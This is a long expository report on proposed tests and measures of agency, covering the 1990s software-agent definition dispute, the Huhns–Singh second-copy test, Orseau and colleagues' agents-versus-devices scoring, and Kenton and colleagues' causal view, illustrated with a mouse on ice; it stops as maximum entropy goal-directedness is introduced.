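# Tests and Causal Definitions of Agency: How to Tell Whether a System Is an Agent

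## Why researchers wanted a test for agents

An agent, in the most general sense, is something that acts. People are the standard example, and many writers extend the word to animals, companies, robots and computer programs. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all use the concept without agreeing on what makes something an agent. Since the 1990s, several researchers have tried to settle the question by observation or experiment. Their proposals include tests based on behaviour alone, measures of how much a system's actions affect its surroundings, and a definition of agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects.

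Philosophers use the word "agent" in a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agents are virtually everywhere, since any two things that affect each other act on each other. Rain is an agent in this sense when it wets the road. The narrow sense, which is more usual, reserves agency for beings that perform intentional actions, and the standard theory explains these actions by the desires, beliefs and intentions that cause them. This theory fits adult humans well but fits simple organisms badly, because such organisms may have no such mental states. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency.

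The disagreement becomes a practical problem once people publish results about agents. In July 1994, the magazine *Communications of the ACM* published two papers that disagreed about what counts as an agent. *Software agents* (Genesereth and Ketchpel, 1994) described agents as programs that exchange messages with their peers in a shared language, and held that they can be as simple as subroutines, the small blocks of code that a larger program calls to do a single job. The other paper, on a system called KidSim for programming agents without a programming language, defined an agent as a persistent piece of software with a specific purpose, and named persistence as the feature that separates agents from subroutines (quoted in Franklin and Graesser, 1996, *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*). Suppose someone had then shown that a system can coordinate a thousand agents with little computation.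 If those agents were message-passing subroutines, the result might not hold for agents in the KidSim sense, and a reader could not have known from the word "agent" which kind the result covered.

### The dispute of the 1990s

According to Nwana and Ndumu's *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, "agent" became a buzzword in the computing press around 1994. In a 1995 seminar paper, Jennings noted that people used the word for anything from Excel's Tip Wizard, which gave users advice, to large expert systems with thousands of lines of code. Nwana warned in *Software agents* (1996) that overuse of the word hid how mixed the research was. He cited one author who counted print monitors and fax redial as simple agents. Other researchers coined synonyms (knowbots, softbots, taskbots, userbots), but Nwana doubted that these solved anything and saw no chance of a consensus definition.

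Franklin and Graesser, at the University of Memphis, reviewed ten definitions then in use and tested several of them on a payroll program. A leading textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If input counts as sensing and output as acting, then every program is an agent, including the payroll program. Pattie Maes of MIT required autonomous action towards goals in a complex, changing environment, and Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether this excluded the payroll program. IBM required "some degree of independence", and they wondered whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month would have enough. José Brustoloni required purposeful action in the real world, which excludes all software. The payroll program was therefore an agent under the textbook's definition,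 a doubtful case under Maes's and IBM's, and not an agent under Brustoloni's.

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and can thereby affect what it senses later. The payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and then stops. A spell checker run on a finished text fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects as the user types might pass. A thermostat and a bacterium both pass. Franklin and Graesser accepted this and conceded that their class was probably too large to be useful without further restrictions.

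In *Agent-Based Engineering, the Web, and Intelligence* (1996), Charles Petrie objected that the clause about future sensing was too open to interpretation to be objective, let alone formal. He agreed that autonomy seemed central to being an agent, but he wanted to know how to define it operationally and what difference it would make to anyone designing software.

In *What is an Agent?* (1994), Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term that confused the research community, though they allowed that disagreement over terminology may hardly matter if many people are building useful applications. Huhns and Singh, in *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*, argued that definitions let people understand each other, and that precise ones let researchers compare systems and judge whether a new one is an advance. They thought this especially important in a young field with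 many separate research centres, though they acknowledged that biology and medicine flourish without good definitions of "life" and "disease".

Later testimony gives this some support. About five years after the boom began, Nwana and Ndumu complained that many papers still confused agents with objects (the ordinary building blocks of object-oriented programs) and that researchers had relabelled old concepts instead of making progress. They had also searched for literature on how to evaluate systems of many agents and found little. These were the opinions of two insiders, who admitted that their views were not widely shared and did not count papers. They mainly blamed researchers for avoiding real-world problems, so a sharper definition would not have fixed everything they criticized.

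### Definitions, tests and measures

A classical definition of an agent would give necessary and sufficient conditions, which every agent meets and nothing else does. Few everyday concepts can be defined this way. Huhns and Singh, in their column *The Agent Test* (1997), borrow an example from the computer scientist Ronald Brachman, who tried to define an elephant as a large, grey, four-legged animal with a trunk. But baby elephants are not large, albino elephants are not grey, and an elephant can lose a leg or its trunk in an accident.

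Huhns and Singh therefore offered a test, which they described as "a filter" and not a prescription. The investigator adds a second copy of a program and checks whether behaviour changes. From here on, an agenthood test means a procedure that sorts systems into agents and non-agents by an observable feature, without stating what agency essentially is. Similarly, people can use litmus paper, which turns red in acid, to sort liquids without knowing what makes a liquid acidic.

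How much a test result proves depends on how the feature it tests for relates to agency. If every agent has the feature, a system without it is not an agent, but a system with it may still not be one. If only agents have the feature, any system that passes is an agent, though failing proves little. Huhns and Singh allow that a test may identify a feature that some agents lack and some non-agents have, in which case the result is only one piece of evidence.

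A measure of agency gives a degree rather than a yes or no, as a pH meter does for acidity. It suits people who think agency comes in degrees, and it avoids arguments about borderline cases. But researchers have to choose a threshold before they can use it to sort agents from other systems, and two laboratories that choose different thresholds will disagree about any system that scores between them.

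Petrie's example of the printer daemon, the background program that handles printing jobs, shows how a vague intuition can become testable. Many people felt that an agent should give its user unexpected but helpful information. An ordinary daemon does this when it emails the user that a file will not print, yet few would call it an agent. Petrie then imagined a daemon that felt more like one. When it could not print because a remote machine was down, it recorded the failure, and the next day, when the machine was running again, it wrote to ask whether the user still wanted the file.

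Petrie thought the underlying difference is that real agents store part of the state of a shared task and reason about changes in it. That is hard to demonstrate from outside. It is easy to check whether a program starts a message of its own accord, long after it has answered the original request, so Petrie made this his criterion for the message-exchanging agents that interested him. He claimed only that it was necessary, and he treated it as a matter of degree, so that a program is an agent to the extent that it collaborates through volunteered messages. Some databases that notify their subscribers of changes would also meet the criterion, though people usually consider them too simple to be agents.

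### What a usable concept of agency needs

These disputes suggest four demands on any proposal for telling agents from other things.

An investigator must be able to check the criteria for agency by watching the system or experimenting on it. Huhns and Singh wanted a property that people could verify or disprove without knowing how the system works inside, partly because its makers may wish to keep that secret.

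Different investigators who apply the test must reach the same verdict. Huhns and Singh contrast their procedure with the Turing test for machine intelligence, which depends on a human judge's subjective assessment. A phrase such as "in pursuit of its own agenda" makes a poor test because two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a thermostat has an agenda.

A test must also give consistent verdicts when the same system is described in different ways. There are usually several reasonable descriptions of a system, which differ in where they draw its boundary or which of its features they include. Franklin and Graesser discuss Sumpy, a program that maintained a Unix file system, and count it both as a single agent and as four: one wanders through the files, one compresses them, one makes backups and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the machine is busy. This difference does little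 harm, because both descriptions identify at least one agent. Opposite verdicts are more troubling. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. A verdict can acceptably depend on some choices if investigators report them. For example, Franklin and Graesser hold that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in an environment without light, and anyone can state which environment they mean. Such dependence becomes a problem when a proposed test gives no way to determine which description to use.

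Finally, a proposal must classify the clear cases correctly. It should count humans as agents, but not a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Kenton and colleagues call such a rock accidentally optimal, because its effect is ideal for some outcome but it would not change if that outcome required something else. Thermostats and bacteria are disputed, so a proposal may reasonably include or exclude them. Without this requirement, the other three would be trivial to satisfy, since even the definition "an agent is anything that weighs more than a kilogram" is observable, produces agreement and survives most redescription.

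The demands conflict. Beliefs and intentions describe human agency well but are hard to observe. Messages that a system sends without being asked are easy to observe, but a test based on them would count databases as agents.

### Policies, interventions and the intentional stance

Most of the proposals use the same few terms. A system's environment is whatever lies outside it, supplies its inputs and is affected by its outputs. A system's policy, or decision rule, specifies how its output depends on the information it receives. A simple thermostat's policy is to switch the heater on below a set temperature and off above it. Policies can involve chance, as when a player bluffs on one hand in ten. A policy also covers situations that have not arisen, so even a long record of past behaviour is usually compatible with more than one policy.

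An intervention sets something from outside instead of observing it. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, so the needle does not cause the weather. Kenton and colleagues express this idea with a standard formal tool, the structural causal model, in which each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. A hard intervention, such as jamming a heater permanently on, replaces the equation with a fixed value. A soft intervention replaces it with a different equation, as when an engineer rewires the heater so that the thermostat's "on" signal cools the room. If a system can learn of an intervention made before it settles on its policy, the policy may adapt. An intervention made afterwards leaves the old policy in place, even where it no longer makes sense.

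The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by ascribing beliefs and goals to it and assuming that it will act sensibly given them. He distinguished it from two other ways of making predictions. The physical stance uses the laws of nature and is the obvious way to predict the path of a rock sliding down a slope, an example used in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. The design stance uses what a thing is built to do, so one can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven because someone set it to, without knowing about its circuits. Stich (2011), in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, quotes Dennett's rule that whatever one can successfully treat from the intentional stance is an "intentional system".

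On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, predictive success determines whether to ascribe both mental states and agency. Most defenders of the standard theory disagree, and hold that the ascription is correct only if the system really has the right internal states. Dennett's position appeals to anyone who wants a test, because observers can score predictions but cannot directly inspect beliefs. It leaves open how much success is enough, and whether the intentional stance must also predict better than the physical and design stances. People's readiness to adopt the intentional stance is no guide to whether a system is an agent, since they tend to attribute desires and intentions even to moving objects in animations.

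### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their ideas with an example small enough to compute by hand, which this report also uses for the other proposals. A mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse receives a utility of 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

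The model has three variables for a single trial: *D* for the direction the mouse chooses, *X* for the square where it ends up, and *U* for the utility. *D* influences *X*, and *X* influences *U*. The mouse's surroundings are described by the probability *p* = 0.75 that it moves in the direction it chose and the probability *q* = 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. The mouse does not know where the cheese is when it chooses, so its policy is a probability of choosing right. It can still learn how often it slips on the ice and where the cheese usually is if the experimenter returns it to the middle square many times.

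If slipping and the position of the cheese are independent, a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. Always choosing right is therefore the best policy. It is also the policy of a clockwork mouse that can only turn right, which would find the cheese on 70 occasions in a hundred as well.

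## Adding a second copy: the Huhns–Singh test

In 1997, Huhns and Singh proposed testing whether a program is an agent by imagining a second copy of it added to the system in which it runs. An agent should behave differently in the presence of the copy than it does alone. They named this the Huhns-Singh Test for Agenthood and developed it further in *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*.

The change has to be substantive, so a program that only runs slower because the computer is busier does not pass. The two copies should "somehow be aware of each other" and adjust their behaviour accordingly. The copy must have the same architecture and functions as the original, but its goals, knowledge or beliefs may differ. The two need not communicate, and neither has to be autonomous, persistent or intelligent, although Huhns and Singh think these qualities would help.

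The idea behind the test is that an agent is something that can function as part of a multiagent system, in which several agents share an environment. Others held similar views at the time. In *Ants don't have Friends*, Dautenhahn reported a consensus that the word "agent" only makes sense where at least two agents interact or communicate.

### Comparing two configurations

In the longer paper, Huhns and Singh try to specify the test well enough for any developer to apply it. They define the *state* of an environment as a snapshot of its resources, such as files, databases and the connections between them, including whether each one is open, locked or deleted. A *history* is a sequence of states from some starting time on. A *configuration* is an environment and the programs running in it, and its *generated set* contains every history that could result.

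Some differences between histories are irrelevant. A second program will almost always leave some trace, such as in the traffic on a network cable. The investigator therefore picks out *distinguished resources*, which bear on the problem the programs are working on. Huhns and Singh call the part of a history that concerns a single resource a *trajectory*. The investigator compares two configurations that are identical except that one contains one more instance of the program. The program passes if the trajectory of any distinguished resource differs between them.

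This comparison is hard to carry out by observation. A generated set covers everything that could happen, but an observer sees only a limited number of runs. Two runs of the same configuration may also differ only because a file was locked during one of them. Huhns and Singh describe the procedure as a mental experiment, and they reach their verdicts by reasoning from the known design of each system. Someone who did not know the design would have to run both configurations many times.

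### Ruling out the environment

Any program changes its surroundings a little when it starts. Two programs that share a processor may slow each other down. They may also deadlock, so that each waits for the other to release a file and neither can continue. Huhns and Singh regard these as effects of the infrastructure, because they can occur without any agent. They therefore require the investigator to make sure that adjusting the environment alone could not have caused the change. If other work on the processor would slow the program just as much, the slowdown does not count.

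The test also relies on four assumptions, some of which concern the environment. Huhns and Singh assume that the environment can change spontaneously but usually for the worse, as when a file becomes locked or a processor overloaded. They rule out "Maxwellian demons", named after Maxwell's imaginary creature that creates order by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. This makes the environment less likely to be responsible when two programs start to divide their work sensibly. They also assume that the environment cannot fake the existence of other agents, which rules out "Cartesian demons", named after the deceiver Descartes imagined.

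The remaining assumptions are that the investigator can observe enough of the environment and the programs' actions, and that a clear boundary separates the supposed agent from its environment. The Huhns–Singh test depends heavily on this boundary because the investigator must decide where the supposed agent ends before adding a second copy of it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) similarly starts by treating agents as entities within a larger system that also contains something else.

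### Which programs pass

The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a research system for tracking vehicles, passes the test. Each of its sensing programs monitors part of an area. When a suspected vehicle enters a region that two programs cover, they work together to confirm it is real, and where their regions adjoin, they piece together its path. A new sensing program would change what the others do by helping to confirm or eliminate their proposed tracks.

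HEARSAY-II, a system for understanding speech, passes for a similar reason. Its specialized programs work on different aspects of an utterance, such as sound or grammar, and exchange hypotheses through a shared data store called a blackboard. Adding another signal-processing program would change what appears on the blackboard and so affect the other programs. Programs that negotiate over the delivery of goods also pass, because adding another such program would affect the negotiations.

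Huhns and Singh say that mail daemons (background programs that handle email), spreadsheets and simple Java applets fail their test. They group spreadsheets with other software that just acts on behalf of a user, although they acknowledge that acting on a user's behalf is a common definition of an agent. Some programs that search the web for documents also fail, because a second searcher would do exactly what the first does and the user would receive two copies of every document. This verdict does not apply to all web searchers. The same 1997 column features a system by Victor Lesser and colleagues in which agents interact with one another as they find and retrieve documents.

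### Two web crawlers

A web crawler fetches pages and follows the links on them. Suppose a crawler working alone on a six-page site fetches every page and saves it in the user's folder. An investigator adds a second crawler, and each keeps its own record of the pages it has visited. Both fetch all six pages, as they would alone, and the folder ends up with twelve documents. The crawlers fail the Huhns–Singh test because neither has adjusted to the other.

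If both crawlers now use the same record, each checks it before fetching a page and skips the page if it is already listed. If they take turns, one fetches pages 1, 3 and 5 and the other 2, 4 and 6. Each fetches three pages instead of six because the other is there, so they pass the test.

The formal criterion gives a different result for the crawlers with separate records. The user's folder is surely a distinguished resource, since the crawlers exist to fill it. It receives six documents with one crawler and twelve with two, so its trajectory differs and the duplicate searchers pass on a literal reading. They pass because the criterion counts everything the second crawler does, not only its effect on the first. An investigator can fix this problem by tracking the original crawler's requests, which stay at six when the records are separate and fall to three when the crawlers share a record.

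The environment check might also exclude the duplicate searchers, since a file system that stored every document twice would have the same effect on the folder. But the same reasoning would exclude the cooperating crawlers, because a crawler working alone would also skip pages 2, 4 and 6 if someone typed them into the record by hand.

The result also depends on where we draw the boundary between the crawler and its environment. Even a lone crawler needs a record of visited pages, or it would keep revisiting pages that link to each other. If the record is part of the crawler, each copy has its own, and the two duplicate each other's work. If the record is part of the environment, both copies use it and they pass the test. The code could be identical except for the name of the file that holds the record. Huhns and Singh assume the investigator has already drawn this boundary, but they give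 no rule for drawing it.

### Two mice and one piece of cheese

The mouse on the ice gives a case with numbers. An experimenter puts a second mouse of the same kind in the middle square, and both go after the same piece of cheese. Suppose that they slip independently and that, if both reach the cheese, each has an even chance of getting it. When both mice choose right, each of them gets the cheese with probability

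0.9 × 0.75 × (0.25 + 0.75/2) + 0.1 × 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.25/2) ≈ 0.44.

The brackets give the chance that the rival either ends up in the other square or arrives and loses the toss. If the rival chose right, a mouse that chose left would get the cheese with probability 0.21. If the rival chose left, going right would still be better, by 0.61 to 0.24. A mouse that chooses well therefore goes right whatever the rival does, as it did when it was alone, although the rival has cut its chance of getting the cheese from 0.70 to 0.44. Judged by their choices, both this mouse and the clockwork mouse fail the test.

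The result is different when the position of the cheese is harder to predict. Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.55. A lone mouse should still go right, which gives it a 0.525 chance of getting the cheese, against 0.475 if it goes left. But if a rival is going right, going left is slightly better, with a chance of 0.38 against 0.36. Two mice that learn from repeated trials might settle into going opposite ways, while two clockwork mice would both keep turning right. In this environment the test does separate mice that adapt from mice that cannot. However, one of the adaptable mice still goes right, just as it did alone, so requiring every instance to behave differently is too strict.

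If an investigator recorded only where the mice ended up and compared generated sets, they would miss the change. A mouse on ice can slip into either square whichever way it chose, so both outcomes are possible under every policy and only their frequencies differ. For systems that involve chance, the investigator has to compare probabilities.

The experimenter could also produce the change without a second mouse. When a rival goes right, a mouse that reaches the cheese has a 0.625 probability of getting it in the right-hand square and a 0.875 probability in the left-hand one. If the experimenter removed the cheese at random to match these probabilities, a lone mouse would also learn to go left. So under a strict reading of the environment check, the adaptable mice fail after all.

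### What the environment check takes for granted

This problem affects every system that passes. A second copy can influence the original only through the environment, such as by sending a message, adding an entry to a record or taking some cheese, so something else could always supply the same input. If investigators may change the environment however they like, nothing passes, because even a vehicle-monitoring program would respond to a forged report.

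Huhns and Singh avoid this result by assuming that the environment cannot fake other agents, so a forged report does not count against the vehicle-monitoring program. But investigators then have to decide which inputs imitate an agent and which are ordinary events, and this is difficult even with very simple devices.

Stations on a shared network can follow a back-off rule. A station sends its data when the line seems free. If another station sends at the same moment, the signals collide, and each station waits a random time before trying again. Two stations will sometimes make each other wait, while a station alone on a quiet line sends without interruption. Huhns and Singh class conflicts over a network as infrastructure, but the back-off rule exists so that stations can share the line, and stations that follow it do behave as if they recognize that others have arrived. However, a burst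 of electrical noise could trigger the same wait. The stations pass the test if the noise counts as an imitation of another station and fail if it counts as an ordinary event.

Two thermostats in one room raise the same difficulty. Suppose each controls its own heater, both have a target of 20 degrees, and one heater alone would have to run 60 per cent of the time. With two identical heaters, each runs about 30 per cent of the time on average. The test allows the copy to have different goals, and the effect can be greater if the thermostats also control cooling and have targets of 19 and 21 degrees. One then cools and the other heats without stopping, so an onlooker might think they were fighting.

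The thermostats pass only if the environment check is left out. They fail the check because sunshine through a window would also reduce the time a heater runs, and a cold draught would also keep it running. But it is unclear why sunshine should count against the thermostats if a forged report does not count against the vehicle-monitoring programs. The natural answer is that the programs exchange information about a shared task, whereas a heater only warms the air, but this relies on a prior idea of what agents do. In the 1997 column, Huhns and Singh wrote that an appropriate change relates to agents "at the knowledge level", which roughly means that it concerns what they know and not the machinery they run on. In the longer paper, the change must relate to "agents themselves". Under both wordings, the check is somewhat circular, because applying it requires some idea of what an agent is.

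Decoys partly solve this problem. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023) tested simulated agents with decoy objects and with partners whose controllers differed from their own. A decoy for a thermostat could be a heater on a fixed timetable. Unlike a second thermostat, it would not run less when the first heater ran more. By comparing the two, an investigator could find out whether the systems influence each other without defining an agent. But two thermostats do influence each other, so this comparison would not exclude them.

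An investigator can also look inside the system. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, proposes investigating both the architecture and the behaviour of artificial systems. An investigator who could see how a vehicle-monitoring program uses reports from its neighbours would have a reason to treat it differently from a thermostat. But investigators can't look inside a system if its makers keep the design secret.

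### Programs of different types

A program may ignore copies of itself but interact with programs of another kind. Huhns and Singh therefore distinguish *autosocial* agents, which respond to their own type, from *heterosocial* agents, which respond to a different type. When the two programs are of different types, one of them may cause the whole change. A program that deletes files will affect a program that backs them up, even if the deleting program runs as before.

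To exclude such cases, they require that if X behaves differently because of Y, then Y must also behave differently because of X. They compare X alone, Y alone and both together. If the joint configuration differs from each of the others, both programs pass. They call the underlying principle the symmetry thesis: if A is an agent because it interacts socially with B, then B is also social because it interacts with A.

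The comparison does not enforce the requirement, because two programs that never interact can pass it. Suppose one program compresses pictures, another sorts text files, and neither affects the other. When both run, the pictures shrink and the text files move. When only one runs, only one of these things happens. Running both therefore gives a different result from running either alone, so both programs pass. As with the crawlers, the investigator needs to track what each program does and check whether that changes when the other is running.

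The heterosocial test is also not transitive. A buyer's program may negotiate with a broker's program, and the broker's program with a seller's, even if the buyer's and seller's programs never affect each other. A program therefore passes or fails only relative to a particular partner, and failing with one does not show that it would fail with all others.

Almost anything might pass the heterosocial version of the test if the investigator can choose from enough partners. A mail daemon fails the test when paired with a second mail daemon. But a mail daemon and a mail program do change each other's behaviour, because the daemon delivers messages the program sends it and the program displays an error when the daemon returns one. The same is true of most pairs of programs that send data in both directions, so the heterosocial version depends even more on the investigator's judgement about which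 changes are social and which are infrastructure.

### Agents that work alone

The test can also miss systems that many people would call agents. Suppose a program plays solitaire, planning many moves ahead and revising its plan as it turns over new cards. Two copies would play separate games without responding to each other, so the program fails, and there is no obvious partner with which it would pass. Solitary animals usually do better. For example, a bear that hunts alone will probably change its route when another bear arrives.

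Many writers accept that a system can be an agent without other agents around it. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* treats an agent that is alone in its environment as an ordinary case, and the presence of others as a complication. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets three minimum requirements, none of which involves a second agent: a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour and a state that persists between interactions. Anyone who accepts such a view will think that Huhns and Singh are testing for sociability rather than agency.

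The number of copies already present may matter too. Dautenhahn describes insect colonies as anonymous societies, whose members do not recognize each other individually, and notes that when a single bee is removed from a hive, the others do not search for it. Adding one bee to thousands would probably cause little observable change, whereas adding a second bee might well affect the first. Huhns and Singh state their test for systems that contain one or more reputed agents, but their instructions for applying it begin with just one.

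### The reply that a test is only a filter

Huhns and Singh are inconsistent about what passing or failing their test establishes, and this affects how damaging these cases are. When they explain how to apply the test, they write that a program that behaves no differently is not an agent, which makes passing a necessary condition. Later they write that people can use it as a sufficiency test, meaning that passing is enough. In their introduction they disclaim both. The solitaire program is a counterexample only if passing is necessary, and the network stations are counterexamples only if passing is sufficient.

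Huhns and Singh defend their test by saying it is only a filter, which is reasonable up to a point. Medical tests also miss some patients and give false alarms for others, but doctors can estimate how often by comparing the results with a more reliable diagnosis. Huhns and Singh have no such standard for agency. They apply their test to a few systems that researchers had designed as groups of interacting agents and to a few ordinary programs, and the verdicts match their expectations. A result is therefore some evidence about whether a system is an agent, but nobody can say how strong.

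Huhns and Singh compare their proposal to Church's thesis, which identifies the informal idea of computation with a precise mathematical one. Nobody can prove such a claim, because one side of it is informal, but evidence can support it. The evidence for Church's thesis is that every reasonable definition of computation turned out to be equivalent to the Turing machine, a simple idealized computer. The evidence for the agent test is far weaker, consisting of Huhns and Singh's own verdicts on a handful of systems. Rival definitions of "agent" in the 1990s classified even a payroll program differently.

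The Turing test is a closer comparison, since a machine might be intelligent even if it could not pass for a human in conversation. The agent test has no human judge, but the investigator must still use judgement to select the distinguished resources and decide which changes are mere infrastructure.

### Later use of the test

Huhns and Singh soon used the word "agent" more loosely. *All Agents Are Not Created Equal* (1998) describes an information system built from many kinds of agent. Some are wrappers, which translate commands into the language of a particular database. Two wrappers for the same database could translate commands without adjusting to each other, so they would probably fail the autosocial test. They might pass the heterosocial version when tested with the programs that send them queries, but an ordinary database might too.

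A later chapter, *Multiagent Systems for Internet Applications* (Huhns and Stephens, 2004), conflicts more clearly with the test. It gives the shopbot as a typical agent on the web of the time. A shopbot visits retailers' online catalogues and reports the prices of an item its user may want to buy. Two shopbots with the same request would return the same list, which is why Huhns and Singh had refused to count duplicate web searchers as agents. The chapter also lists features that matter for building agents, including persistence and autonomy, neither of which the 1997 test required.

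There is little sign that other researchers adopted the test. Kenton and colleagues cited Dennett, Norbert Wiener and two recent writers as examples of earlier informal accounts of agents that fit their own, but did not cite Huhns and Singh. The idea behind the test lasted longer than the procedure, since Huhns and Stephens still distinguish agents from web services partly because a web service has information only about itself, while agents can learn about other agents and what they can do.

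## Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

On Dennett's view, a system is an agent if ascribing goals to it helps people predict what it does. Since 2018, several groups have tried to turn this idea into a calculation. They record a system's behaviour, work out how well a particular goal would have predicted it, and compare that with how well it could be predicted without a goal. This doesn't require a second copy of the system, so it also works for a solitaire program or a mouse alone on the ice.

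### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same system. A device description gives the output for each input directly, as in "if the temperature is below the target, start heating". An agent description gives a goal, as in "keep the temperature close to the target", and the observer has to work out which outputs would achieve it. Every system can be described both ways, so the test is which description better explains what the system did.

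The answer takes the form of a probability. Let *x* be the inputs that the system received and *y* the outputs that it produced. *M*d is the probability of those outputs, given those inputs, if the system is a device, and *M*g is the same probability if it is an agent. The observer starts with even odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

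P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d).

The observer does not know which device or which goal to consider, so both quantities are weighted averages over many candidates:

*M*d = Σ *w*(*d*) × P(*y* | *x*, device *d*)

*M*g = Σ *w*(*u*) × P(*y* | *x*, agent with goal *u*)

An agent in this scheme picks one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and mistakenly picks some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so the observer doesn't need to know in advance how competent the agent is.

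Simpler descriptions get more weight. In the most general version, a description of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This fits Dennett's judgements about several examples. Someone who describes a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as an agent. Describing the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. The network only reacts to the current position, so a system can count as an agent by this measure without planning ahead.

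The result also depends on how the observer weights descriptions. If the weights depend only on length, a device description can include a general planning program and then state the goal, so an agent description can never be shorter by more than the length of that planner. If the weights also penalize slow programs, the agent description has an unfair advantage because the time the observer spends planning isn't counted, and almost everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving a goal of length ℓ a weight such as 2^(−2ℓ), but they give no argument for that particular penalty. They describe the probability as subjective and accept that it varies with what the observer knows.

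### Trajectories in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter steers the triangle along a path and calculates how probable that path is under each kind of description. The agent descriptions cover four goals, one for each balloon, weighted equally. In the device descriptions, the next move depends only on the last move and what is in the cell ahead. This gives 24 situations and over a hundred trillion possible rules. The devices may also depart from their rules at random.

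The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit. A difference of 2.3 corresponds to a tenfold difference in probability.

| Path of the triangle | Devices | Agents | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
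| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | almost 1 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The triangle still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a device that ignored the balloon would be unlikely to reach it.

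The triangle that changed its target counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals occasionally. If an agent must keep a single goal throughout, the score for the agent description rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the device description fits better. The verdict on the triangle that turned at walls also depends on which agents the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say this triangle wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls is not among their four goals.

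The random path shows another limitation, which is that the formula compares only two kinds of description. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, which is better than either kind achieved. The 92 per cent probability of being a device therefore only means that devices fitted slightly less badly. The researchers designed these few demonstrations themselves and left it to later work to check whether the probabilities match human judgements.

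### One choice, and a rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues object that the method cannot work when a system makes a single choice between two options, because a description of the choice in terms of a goal cannot be much shorter than simply stating the choice.

The mouse on the ice makes this exact. The mouse cannot see the cheese, so a device description needs only one number, its probability of going right. An agent description also needs only one number, the probability that it makes the better choice, and the better choice is always right. If the mouse goes right *k* times in *n* trials, the formulas that Orseau and colleagues used in the grid world give the same result for both:

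*M*d = *M*g = *k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

If the mouse goes right ten times out of ten, both are 1/11, and if it goes right nine times, both are 1/110. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at one half, no matter how long the observer watches or what the mouse does.

The objection is weaker when the mouse has something to respond to. Suppose it can see the cheese, which is on the left in five trials and on the right in five, and it goes towards the cheese every time. The agent description still has one unknown number and gives the record a probability of 1/11. The device description needs a separate number for each position of the cheese and gives the record a probability of (1/6)² = 1/36, so the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 77 per cent. For a clockwork mouse that always turns right, the agent description gives 1/2772 and the device description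 again gives 1/36, so the probability that the mouse is an agent falls to about 1 per cent.

This result assumes that cheese is the only goal considered. If the observer adds the goal of being in the right-hand square and weights the two goals equally, both mice have a 62 per cent probability of being agents, because the right-hand square explains the clockwork mouse's behaviour as well as cheese explains the other mouse's.

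Kenton and colleagues also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count accidentally optimal systems as agents. For example, it cannot distinguish a rock that happens to block a pipe from one that chose its size to stop the water, because both behave the same way.

An ordinary rock is a weak example, since "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any description that mentions a goal. The objection is stronger for an irregular rock that exactly fits an irregular pipe. Describing its outline would take many bits, but "whatever shape blocks this pipe" takes few, so the rock would probably score as an agent. Orseau and colleagues could reply that such coincidences are rare and that a high probability will usually be correct. But an observer who learned that the rock had rolled down a hill into the pipe would have to change the prior odds by hand, because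 the formula only uses the record. Kenton and colleagues would ask whether the rock would be different if the pipe were wider, which no record of this pipe can show.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into two classes. Its measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

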